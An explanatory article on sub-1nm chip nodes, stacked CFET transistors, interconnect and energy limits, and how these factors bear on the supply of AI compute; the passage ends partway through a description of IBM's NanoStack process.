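# Sub-1nm transistors, 3D-stacked chips and the compute available to future AI systems

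## Node names, transistor types and how AI compute is counted

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that holds billions of electrical switches, called transistors, and the metal wiring between them. Since the 1960s chipmakers have made computers faster and cheaper mainly by shrinking transistors, which fits more of them into the same area with each generation of chips. This trend is called Moore's Law. The newest generation in mass production is called 2 nanometres (2nm; a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began mass-producing it in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026).

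Chipmakers and research institutes have also published plans for generations with names below one nanometre, such as A7, for 7 angstroms or 0.7nm. They cannot reach these generations by shrinking features alone, so they plan to eventually stack transistors on top of each other. Separately, chipmakers already stack whole chips, or mount several in one package, in AI products. Each of these methods could increase the computing power available to AI systems, but they affect different parts of the supply.

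### What a transistor does

A transistor has a gate, a source and a drain. Horiguchi and Tokei, two programme directors at the Belgian chip research institute imec, explain that the voltage on the gate controls whether current can flow through the channel, the strip of silicon between source and drain. Engineers want a transistor to carry a lot of current when it is on, leak very little when it is off, and switch quickly between the two. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) attributes every redesign of the transistor to those demands.

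Logic circuits need two kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type conducts when its gate voltage is low. The simplest logic circuit, the inverter, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A p-type transistor connects the inverter's output to the power supply, an n-type transistor connects the same output to ground, and a single input drives both gates. A high input switches the n-type on and the p-type off, so the output drops to ground. A low input does the reverse. Either way, one transistor is off, so no steady current runs from supply to ground, and the circuit draws power mainly when it switches.

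A circuit built from n-type transistors alone has no such protection and keeps drawing current in one of its two states. This is why the paired design, called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), took over in the 1980s. Lower current also allowed higher speeds and denser chips, according to an article by Intel engineers that StatNano (2022) reproduced. But the pairing takes up space, because every logic circuit has an n-type and a p-type side, and until now the two have sat next to each other with a gap between them.

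### Why nothing in a 2nm chip measures 2nm

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and the number in its name was once a measurement. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, traces the number to the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance from one metal wire to the next, two lengths that were about equal for decades. Chipmakers cut both by about 30% per generation, which roughly halved a circuit's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled density.

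Gate length and half-pitch began to differ in the mid-1990s. Chipmakers shortened gates faster than other features to gain speed, so the 130nm node had 70nm gates. Later they found ways to improve transistors while barely shortening the gate. Intel's 22nm node of 2011 had gates 26nm long, a half-pitch of 40nm and silicon fins 8nm wide. Paolo Gargini, the Intel veteran who led the roadmap of the engineering society IEEE, said that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning". Node names still fell by 30% a step, and the planned series of 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 and 0.5nm continues the pattern. Taken literally, 0.7nm would be the width of three or four silicon atoms. By the old definition, the generation sold as "5nm" was at 18nm, according to the IEEE roadmap as reported in *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020). The 18nm figure is half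 of the 36nm wire spacing that Moore gives for that generation.

Three dimensions do describe a chip: gate pitch, metal pitch and cell height. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuit blocks. The gate pitch, or CPP, is the distance from one gate to the next, and it largely sets a cell's width. The metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires. Engineers often measure cell height in "tracks", the number of wires that fit across the cell, so a six-track (6T) cell with a metal pitch of 22nm is 132nm high. In imec's 2026 roadmap, as Always Be Curious describes it, these dimensions change as follows between today's node and A3, a distant successor of A7.

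| Dimension | N2 ("2nm") | A3 ("0.3nm") | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 48nm | 39nm | 1.2-fold |
| Cell height | about 132nm | about 50nm | 2.6-fold |
| Metal pitch | 22nm | 12–16nm | 1.4- to 1.8-fold |

Gate pitch times cell height, the usual proxy for a cell's area, falls from about 6,300 to 1,950 square nanometres over the whole series of nodes, a 3.2-fold gain in density. If the node names were real lengths, the gain would be 44-fold. Nearly all of the planned improvement comes from shorter cells, because gates can hardly move closer together. Shorter cells leave less room for n-type and p-type transistors side by side.

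Even cell area is only a proxy for logic density, the number of logic transistors per square millimetre. In 2017, Mark Bohr of Intel proposed averaging the densities of a simple circuit and a complex one, weighted by how often designs use each, and reporting SRAM separately. SRAM, the fast memory built into a logic chip, packs more tightly than logic but has lately shrunk more slowly. Processors contain different proportions of logic and SRAM, so products made on the same node differ in density. Gargini proposed labelling each node by its gate pitch, metal pitch and number of transistor layers, which made the 5nm generation "G48M36T1". The last number has been 1 throughout the history of commercial silicon logic, but stacking transistors would raise it.

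### From flat transistors to stacked ones

The original planar transistor lay flat in the silicon with its gate on top. As gates became shorter, the drain voltage also began to influence the channel, and current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. The FinFET reduced this leakage by raising the channel into an upright fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. Manufacturers later made the fins taller to carry more current without taking up more area.

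Shorter cells leave less room for fins. Horiguchi and Tokei write that the 6T cells of the 7nm generation had room for two fins per transistor, but a 5T cell has room for only one, which cannot supply enough current even if it is made taller. The nanosheet transistor, also called the gate-all-around transistor, replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, like a FinFET laid on its side and cut into slices. Factories make it by depositing alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etching away only the silicon-germanium, and filling the gaps with gate material, which then surrounds every sheet. Designers can make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power. The 2nm generation uses this transistor, and Intel sells its version as RibbonFET.

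Nanosheet designs still have a sideways gap between the n-type and p-type transistors. An intermediate design, the forksheet, puts an insulating wall in the gap so the two can sit closer together. Imec's simulations suggested that this could shrink a cell from 5 tracks to 4.3. The CFET (complementary field-effect transistor) removes the gap by stacking one transistor on top of the other. According to Moore in *Intel's Stacked Nanosheet Transistors Could Be the Next Step in Moore's Law*, imec pioneered the idea and eventually aims for three-track cells.

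In BINUS University's *3D-Stacked CMOS Takes Moore's Law to New Heights* (2022), another copy of the Intel article, the engineers estimate that stacking the pair reduces logic area by 30 to 50%, which fits 1.4 to 2 times as many circuits in the same space. The upper figure matches their result for a single inverter. Larger circuits gain less because they need room for wiring to every cell and for contacts that pass the upper transistor to reach the lower one.

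Nenni (2025), in *CFET (Complementary FET) Wiki*, distinguishes two ways to build a CFET. For a monolithic CFET, the factory forms both transistors in one layered wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are made), which requires very precise work in a deep, narrow structure. For a sequential CFET, the factory finishes the lower transistor, bonds a second layer of silicon on top and builds the upper transistor there, at temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the layers below. Stacked transistors, including IBM's NanoStack, are still laboratory devices, and imec expects in its roadmap that CFETs will reach mass production only in the early 2030s.

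Backside power delivery arrives sooner. In most chips today, power comes in from the top and may cross 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches a transistor. Delivering it from underneath shortens the path and frees the upper wiring for signals, so designers can pack cells more tightly.

### Three things called 3D

Chip announcements use "3D" for stacked transistors, for stacked chips, and sometimes for chips that lie next to each other. A CFET stacks transistors within a single chip. The factory makes both layers on one wafer, and the vertical connections join individual transistors.

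Die stacking joins separately made chips, called dies, face to face or back to face. Intel's Foveros is an example, and HotHardware's *Intel Demos Transistor Scaling Breakthroughs That Keep Moore's Law Alive And Well* contrasts it with the company's stacked transistors. The connections between dies are far coarser than those between stacked transistors. The densest published figure that Moore found in 2020, for a TSMC process, was 12,000 connections per square millimetre. 7nm chips then held about 100 million transistors in the same area, or roughly 8,000 for each connection. That is enough to link a processor to a block of memory, but not to split each logic circuit between two chips. Bonding has become finer since, and Nenni reports that research is heading towards a spacing of about 250nm, which is still five times the gate pitch of N2.

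Advanced packaging, also called 2.5D, sets chips side by side on a common base. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and its memory sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI). The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is a stack of memory dies, so an ordinary AI package already contains stacked dies. Packages must combine several processor dies because a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, can expose only about 800 square millimetres at once. This area, called the reticle, limits the size of a single die and is the unit in which package sizes are measured.

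### Units of AI compute

AI models work by multiplying and adding numbers, and a chip's speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP/s figure means little without the precision of the numbers, which is the number of bits used to store each one. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a chip can look twice as fast because its maker quotes its speed for a lower-precision format.

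Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("Dense" means the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.) Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Counting chips without this conversion can be very misleading. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated sales of 139,000 Nvidia H20s, which were weakened to comply with US export rules, and 34,000 AMD MI300Xs. The H20s came to 21,000 H100-equivalents and the MI300Xs to 46,000.

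H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak compute, but real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the first result, which is that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and packaging can therefore add a lot of usable capacity that H100-equivalents do not measure.

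Compute sold in a quarter also differs from total compute installed. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total compute delivered so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This total includes chips that have not yet been installed and does not subtract retired ones. Epoch AI assumes that chips have a working life of three to six years, so retirements hardly affect the total while sales grow this fast.

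A new chip technology adds to the total stock of chips only through new sales. If yearly sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the latest year accounts for 60% of everything ever sold (1 − 1/2.5) and the latest two for 84%. If all new chips used the technology, they would make up most of the stock within about a year at that pace, and would take longer if growth slowed.

### From wafers to compute

New compute can be broken into four factors:

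**new compute per year = wafers made for AI × good chip area per wafer × transistors per area × useful operations per second per transistor**

The units cancel, so the equation holds by definition. The result converts directly into H100-equivalents if the last factor uses peak 8-bit operations, and measures useful compute if it uses the operations that a real workload completes.

The first two factors follow from Epoch AI's method of estimating wafer use, which divides the number of chips by the product of the dies per wafer, the share of dies that work and the share of those that survive packaging. Typically 50 to 85% of advanced dies work, and the share is lower for large dies than for small ones. Suppose that 60 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a standard 300mm wafer, that 70% of them work and that 97% of those survive packaging. About 41 good dies remain, with a total area of about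 33,000 square millimetres, less than half of the wafer's surface.

| Change | Factor it raises | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Denser node, stacked transistors | Transistors per area | Lower yield at first; heat may force slower operation |
| Backside power delivery | Transistors per area; operations per transistor | Extra manufacturing steps |
| Die stacking, larger packages | Operations per transistor, through faster access to data | More wafer area per package |
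| Lower precision, better chip design | Operations per transistor | Coarser arithmetic; less flexible chips |
| Better yield | Good area per wafer | |
| New factories, or wafers diverted from other products | Wafers made for AI | Capital; fewer chips for phones and computers |

Die stacking and larger packages are easy to overrate because they make each product more powerful without increasing the total compute from a fixed number of dies. A factory that turns 1,000 wafers into 40,000 good dies can sell 40,000 packages with one die each, or 20,000 packages that each have two dies and are twice as powerful. Total compute is the same either way. A node with 1.5 times the density would give the same 40,000 dies 1.5 times the transistors, and total compute would rise by half if each transistor did as much work as before. Dies and packages are also easily confused in shipment figures. Nvidia's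 Blackwell processor has two dies per package, and when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, he was counting dies, so the number of packages was three million.

Packaging can still raise the total indirectly. Transistors that wait less for data complete more operations, and splitting a processor into smaller dies reduces the wafer area lost to defects. Chipmakers can also make a stack's cache memory on an older, cheaper node and reserve wafers on the newest node for logic.

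Compute can also grow without improvements in density. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips took only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, but about 87% of its CoWoS packaging and 90% of the world's HBM. In the equation, a shortage of packaging or memory reduces the number of wafers made for AI, because processor dies that can't be made into finished chips are of no use. While that shortage lasts, a denser node has the added advantage of fitting more transistors into each package.

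## What physics says about the limits of shrinking

Physics limits how many transistors fit into an area and how much work each can do before the chip gets too hot. These are two of the four factors behind new compute. For about three decades, one set of design rules improved both at once, but the rules stopped working in the mid-2000s.

### Dennard scaling and the 60-millivolt limit

To switch a transistor, a circuit must charge the gate and the wire attached to it. This takes energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge they hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. The electric fields inside stay the same, so the small transistor behaves like the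 large one, only faster. Its power use falls in proportion to its area, so each square millimetre of chip gives off no more heat than before. They built transistors with gate insulators 100nm and 20nm thick, and the measured current-voltage curves nearly matched after they rescaled voltage and current by five.

If every length falls to 0.7 times its old value in one generation, capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times theirs, so each switch needs 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 times the energy. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as often. The chip therefore does about 2.9 times the work while producing about the same heat as before (0.34 × 2 × 1.4 ≈ 0.95).

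If the voltage stays fixed, each switch needs 0.7 times the energy, and the same increase in transistors and speed doubles the heat. If the chip can't get any hotter, designers must lower the switching rate to 0.7 times its value before the shrink, and the chip does only 1.4 times the work.

The industry has been much closer to the second case for twenty years. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that designers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at the 130nm generation. About two decades later it was roughly 0.7 volts, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Because energy depends on the square of voltage, the first drop cut energy by a factor of 15 and the second by a factor of 3.4.

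Voltage stopped falling because electrons have thermal energy. A transistor that is off holds back electrons with an energy barrier, which the gate raises or lowers. Some electrons always have enough energy to cross it, and their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. At room temperature, the gate voltage must change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current they carry tenfold. This minimum is (kT/q) × ln 10, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and q the charge of an electron, so it rises to 70 millivolts at 80°C. The formula does not depend on the transistor's size or material, and *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) gives the same limit for transistors made from carbon nanotubes.

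Leakage therefore depends on the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on. Each tenfold drop in current takes at least 60 millivolts, so with a threshold of 300 millivolts, the current at zero gate voltage is at best one 100,000th of the current at threshold. At that limit, halving the threshold raises leakage more than 300-fold, which is too much for a processor with tens of billions of transistors. The supply voltage also has to stay well above the threshold, or the transistors switch too slowly. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that the voltage needed for each tenfold drop in current does not shrink with the transistor.

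The gate insulator reached a separate limit at a thickness of about seven atoms, below which it leaked heavily, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). In 2007 chipmakers redesigned it around materials such as hafnium oxide, which solved the leakage problem but did not change the 60-millivolt limit. Experimental transistors in which electrons tunnel through the barrier can get below 60 millivolts, but no AI chip uses them.

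Running circuits in parallel is one way to save energy when the threshold voltage is fixed. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. AI arithmetic is easy to split across many units, so AI chips can still use extra transistors to provide more compute when clock speeds barely rise.

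### Why the gate pitch stalls

Transistors with short gates leak current, but each redesign has let engineers shorten the gate further. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* puts the shortest practical gate at about 30nm for planar transistors, 16nm for FinFETs and 13nm for nanosheets.

Making the channel thinner helps too, but electrons move poorly through silicon thinner than about 5nm. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, report that a transistor with a gate shorter than 10nm needs a channel well under 5nm thick to keep the voltage required for a tenfold change in current below 70 millivolts. Below 10nm, electrons also begin to tunnel straight from source to drain, through the barrier instead of over it. *Quantum Transport Simulation of Sub-1-nm Gate Length Monolayer MoS2 Transistors* (2024) simulates a device whose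 gate is actually shorter than 1nm, with a channel made of a single layer of molybdenum disulphide. Most of the current that flows when the device is off comes from tunnelling.

None of these lengths is an absolute barrier. Semiconductor Digest reported that Intel has made silicon nanosheet transistors with 6nm gates in the laboratory. But shortening the gate has a limited effect on density, because the gate pitch also includes a metal contact and two insulating spacers. At N2's pitch of 48nm, a 13nm gate leaves 35nm for the contact and spacers. Changing only the gate length, to 6nm, would cut the pitch by 15%, to 41nm.

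Contacts and spacers are also hard to shrink, because a narrower contact has higher resistance and a thinner spacer adds capacitance. In *Challenges and Limitations of CMOS Scaling for FinFET and Beyond Architectures*, Razavieh, Zeitzoff and Nowak (2019) concluded that gate control and contact resistance together set a minimum pitch for transistors in which current flows horizontally. Below that pitch, they expect the current to drop significantly. Engineers working on the IEEE roadmap had similarly expected channel length to settle at around 12nm and leave no room for contacts, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. Such reasoning is more reliable for predicting lengths than dates. The same engineers expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024, but TSMC began producing a denser generation in 2025.

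According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the gate pitch in imec's current roadmap stops shrinking at 42nm, but cells keep getting smaller. The limits on gate length and contacts apply only along the direction of the current, which is the width of the cell, so they do not prevent forksheets and CFETs from making cells shorter.

### Narrower wires

Dennard scaling never made wires faster. When a wire's width, thickness and length shrink by the same factor, its resistance rises and a signal takes just as long to cross it. This assumes the metal's conductivity stays the same, which Dennard and colleagues expected to hold until wires became about as thin as the distance an electron travels between collisions.

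Electrons in copper travel about 39nm between collisions, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (Maeng, Lim and colleagues, 2026). N2's metal pitch is 22nm, so its narrowest wires are only about 11nm wide, and electrons keep hitting the surfaces and the boundaries between crystal grains. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (Islam and Hopkins, 2026) compares metals using a simple model in which resistivity rises by a factor of 1 + λ/d, where λ is the distance between collisions and d is the thickness of the metal. The factor is 4.6 for 11nm of copper and 1.5 for the same thickness of ruthenium, which has a λ of about 6nm.

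Ruthenium has more than four times copper's resistivity in bulk, so an 11nm wire made entirely of copper would still have lower resistance than one made of ruthenium. But copper wires need a lining to stop copper atoms from drifting into the surrounding insulator. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) notes that manufacturers cannot thin this lining below a certain point without making the wire unreliable. A 3nm lining on both sides of an 11nm wire would leave 5nm of copper.

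Islam and Hopkins measured thin films of six metals and found that copper performed best above about 20nm, but lost its advantage in thinner films once they included a 3nm tantalum lining. Their calculation probably overstates the lining's effect, because it adds the two metals' resistances as though current had to pass through one and then the other. Current flowing along a wire can stay in the copper, although the lining still reduces the copper's width.

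Changing the metal is therefore a workable response, and laboratories have made good progress with it. Wong and colleagues report that imec built two layers of ruthenium wiring at a 16nm pitch, the spacing its roadmap gives for A7, with a yield above 80%. Samsung cut the resistance of very fine ruthenium lines by 46% by aligning the metal's crystals. In earlier-stage work, Maeng and colleagues screened 2,106 ruthenium compounds by computer and picked out 61 candidates, of which chemists have so far made only 14.

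Resistance slows signals and wastes voltage, but the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per unit length stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. At a given voltage, then, sending a signal takes less energy only if it travels a shorter distance.

### A forecast of when GPUs stop getting faster

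In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) tried to estimate when transistors would reach their size limits. They collected data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that process size and the number of cores together accounted for 95% of the variation in peak speed. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit.

In a simulation of GPU progress, process size stops shrinking at a value drawn at random, mostly between 0.7nm and 3nm. The lower figure is the width of the thinnest fin in a laboratory transistor, not much more than the width of one silicon atom. After that, a GPU can improve only by dividing its transistors among more and simpler cores, until each core has about as few transistors as the leanest designs so far, between 600,000 and a few million. Across 1,000 simulated paths, the median date was 2030 for the limit on process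 size and 2033 for the limit on core size. The fastest simulated GPUs levelled off at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

The dates deserve little weight, because "process size" is the number in the node's name, not a real dimension. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew this and used it because it had tracked the smallest part of a transistor well in the past. But they then gave it a physical lower limit, and node names have no such limit. The names on imec's roadmap continue well below 0.7nm.

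Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra processor of 2025, which combines two large dies, at about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second. Its Rubin processor of 2026, also with two large dies, is rated at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, just inside the range where the forecast shows progress stopping. Both the ratings and the forecast exclude tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. With its tensor cores, Blackwell Ultra performs 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. AI compute could therefore keep growing for years after the performance measured in the forecast had levelled off.

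The forecast also leaves out 3D designs and prices. In a discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance* on the forum LessWrong, its authors said they had wanted to predict speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate. Prices can't be derived from physics, since the cost of a transistor depends on factories, yields and competition.

### A ceiling on operations per joule

A ceiling on energy efficiency matters more for AI, since a data centre with a fixed power supply can increase its compute only by doing more operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum efficiency of today's kind of digital chip. For each 4-bit operation, they added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. The wire energy is the number of wires × capacitance per unit length × wire length × V², where V is the voltage.

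| Quantity | Assumed range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates of the physical minimum |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier, with and without control circuits |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | Today's value and a tenth of it |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190nm | Five times a gate pitch of 2.5 to 38nm |
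| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Circuit studies; IEEE roadmap |

Randomly sampling these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of an H100, after adjusting for the H100's 16-bit arithmetic. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Much of that gain depends on much shorter wires and a much lower voltage, which no industry roadmap includes. The 2022 IEEE roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, projects a gate pitch of 38nm, a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and no fall in wire capacitance by 2037. Putting those values into their formula, with 300 switches per operation, gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, only 11 times the H100's efficiency.

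Chips released since then have closed little of the gap. At its maximum power of 1,400 watts, Blackwell Ultra performs 1.8 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100, which is still about 160-fold short of the central estimate. For 4-bit operations the gap is about 440-fold, because Ho and colleagues assumed that 4-bit arithmetic needs a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit, while Blackwell Ultra is only six times as fast at 4-bit as at 16-bit. If efficiency keeps doubling roughly every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about two decades.

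The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is even further away. It equals kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, more than 30,000 times as much. Storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. Voltage, wires and cooling will constrain every chip made this decade long before this limit does. Reversible circuits, which recover the energy instead of turning it into heat, could in principle go below the limit, but they would require a very different kind of chip.

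Better chip design could bring gains that an estimate based on transistors can't predict. By Ho and colleagues' rough count, the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Their central estimate also leaves out the wires outside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times their figure for a 16-bit operation, and most of that energy goes into wires that smaller transistors would not shorten.

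## Stacked transistors built in the laboratory

The gate pitch can't shrink much further, so denser logic depends on shorter cells. Stacking the n-type and p-type transistors shortens a cell more than any other planned change. The French laboratory CEA-Leti proposed the idea around 2006, according to TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* (2026). IBM, imec, Intel, Samsung and TSMC have since built stacked transistors. The largest circuit reported so far contains about a thousand stacked transistors, while an AI processor contains tens of billions of transistors.

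### Building both transistors in one wafer

A monolithic CFET begins like a nanosheet transistor, but with enough sheets for two transistors. Liao, Yang and colleagues, in *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch*, described TSMC's method in December 2023 at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), a yearly conference where chipmakers present new transistors. The main steps are:

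1. Engineers deposit alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. One layer in the middle contains extra germanium.
2. They etch the layers into narrow strips and lay temporary gates across them, 48nm apart.
3. They cut down through the strips between the gates to make room for the sources and drains. They also etch out the middle layer, which the extra germanium makes easier to remove selectively, and put an insulator in its place.
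4. They cover the upper sheets with a protective liner and grow the p-type source and drain on the lower sheets.
5. They add more insulator, etch it back until the upper sheets are exposed, and grow the n-type source and drain there.
6. They remove the temporary gates and the remaining silicon-germanium, wrap the bare silicon sheets in gate insulator and metal, and add contacts and wiring.

Much of this work happens at the bottom of a narrow trench, since TSMC's 15nm gates left only 33nm between gates. The depth of the etch in step 5 is critical because it determines how much of the upper sheets the n-type source and drain can grow on. Liao and colleagues found unexpectedly high resistance in their upper transistors and expect to reduce it by improving this etch and the growth that follows.

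Heat also limits what engineers can build on top. Chipmakers normally heat wafers to high temperatures to improve the gate insulator and the sources and drains, but heating the upper transistor also heats the lower one. SemiWiki's report on imec's work at the same conference lists the steps that need lower-temperature replacements: forming the gate insulator, growing the source and drain, and making the metal-silicon layer under each contact.

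Wiring the lower transistor from above requires a contact that runs down beside the upper one. Because this contact takes up area, Liao and colleagues expect stacking to raise density by 1.5 to 2 times, close to the range Intel's engineers gave.

The alternative is to turn the wafer over and reach the lower transistor from behind. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* reports that in an earlier version of this method, the lower source and drain grew from the wafer underneath as well as from the sheets, so their size varied. They also filled space that the contact metal needed, which raised resistance, and some contacts failed. In June 2026 imec presented a new version with an insulating layer beneath the lower transistor. More of the lower transistors worked, and they performed better.

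### From single transistors to small circuits

Intel, Samsung and TSMC showed CFETs at the 2023 IEDM conference, as TechPowerUp reported in *Intel, TSMC, and Samsung, Demo CFETs at IEEE IEDM Conference* (2023). Intel (2023) stacked its transistors at a gate pitch of 60nm and supplied power from the back of the wafer. Each transistor had three sheets, and Intel connected a pair to form an inverter, according to eeNews Europe's *Backside power is key to 1nm scaling says Intel*.

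TSMC's 48nm pitch was much closer to what a product would need, since it equals the gate pitch in imec's description of N2. More than 90% of TSMC's transistors worked, and they carried about a million times as much current when on as when off. But TSMC had not yet made a working pair. It tested the n-type and p-type transistors on separate wafers, each with a gate metal and contacts suited to only one type. A year later, it reported its first complete inverter at the same pitch, as Lammers wrote in Semiconductor Digest.

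At IEDM in December 2025, TSMC presented larger circuits. EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) lists a ring oscillator with 101 stages and the smallest six-transistor SRAM cell yet made. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters. The signal comes back reversed after each trip, so the circuit keeps switching, and its switching speed gives the delay of a single inverter. Wong and colleagues wrote that TSMC had got much further than anyone expected.

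The number of transistors explains that reaction. A loop of 101 inverters needs at least 202 transistors, and the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 puts the whole circuit at about a thousand (*跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年*, 2026). If one transistor in ten failed, the worst case consistent with TSMC's 2023 figure, a loop of 202 would almost never work. For half of these loops to work, no more than about one transistor in 300 can fail. A chip with 100 billion transistors and no spare circuits would need a far lower failure rate, below about one in 140 billion, to reach the same 50% yield.

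Samsung and Intel reported smaller gate pitches in June 2026 at the VLSI Symposium, another major conference for new chip technology. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes Samsung's device as the first to have three sheets in both the upper and the lower transistor. The device's gate pitch is 42nm, the smallest of any CFET, and imec expects gate pitch to stop shrinking at that value for several generations. The third sheet matters because a stacked transistor has to carry as much current as the one it replaces while taking up less area.

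Samsung's *From GAA to 3D Stacked FET* (2026) stresses two other parts of the work. Samsung grew all the silicon layers with very uniform thickness and few defects, since one bad layer weakens the whole transistor. It also had to precisely place the insulator that separates the two transistors. If the insulator is too thin, the transistors interfere with each other, and if it is too thick, the gates become harder to form. Samsung measured individual transistors at many places on the wafer, but the article reports no working circuit.

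Intel did show a circuit, an inverter with a 45nm gate pitch and two sheets per transistor, which worked at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt. Unlike TSMC, Intel put the p-type transistor on top. So far, the CFET with the smallest pitch and the largest CFET circuit come from different companies. More results may follow soon, since the next IEDM meeting is scheduled for 12 to 16 December 2026 (IEDM, *Call for Papers*, 2026).

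### Bonding on a second layer of silicon

A sequential CFET avoids some of the work in deep trenches because engineers build the two transistors in separate layers. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, engineers finish the n-type transistors on one wafer and the p-type on another, then bond the wafers. Neither type has to withstand the steps used to make the other, but each transistor must line up with its partner. At a gate pitch of 42nm, an alignment error of 20nm is almost half the distance to the next gate.

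If researchers instead bond a blank layer of silicon over the lower transistors and then build the upper ones in it, the lithography machine can align the two sets, so the bonding does not have to be as precise. But the lower transistors again have to survive the heat of making the upper ones.

Both methods leave a layer of insulator between the transistors, which adds capacitance. According to IBM's figures, every 10nm of bonding oxide adds about 2.5% to the capacitance of a cell.

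### How IBM builds NanoStack

IBM began working on monolithic stacks in 2014. TechInsights reports that IBM abandoned them in early 2024 and put all its resources into a sequential design, which it calls NanoStack. IBM (2026) announced NanoStack on 25 June 2026 as the first chip technology below one nanometre, at the 0.7nm (7-angstrom) node. It also called NanoStack the first known three-dimensional design based on nanosheets, but Intel and TSMC had both shown stacked nanosheets in 2023.

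More Than Moore gives the order of manufacture:

1. IBM builds the p-type transistors on a first wafer.
2. It bonds a thin layer of silicon from a second wafer on top, then removes the rest of that wafer.
3. It builds the n-type transistors in the new layer, together with their wiring.
4. It attaches a third wafer on top as a support, turns the stack over and removes the first wafer.
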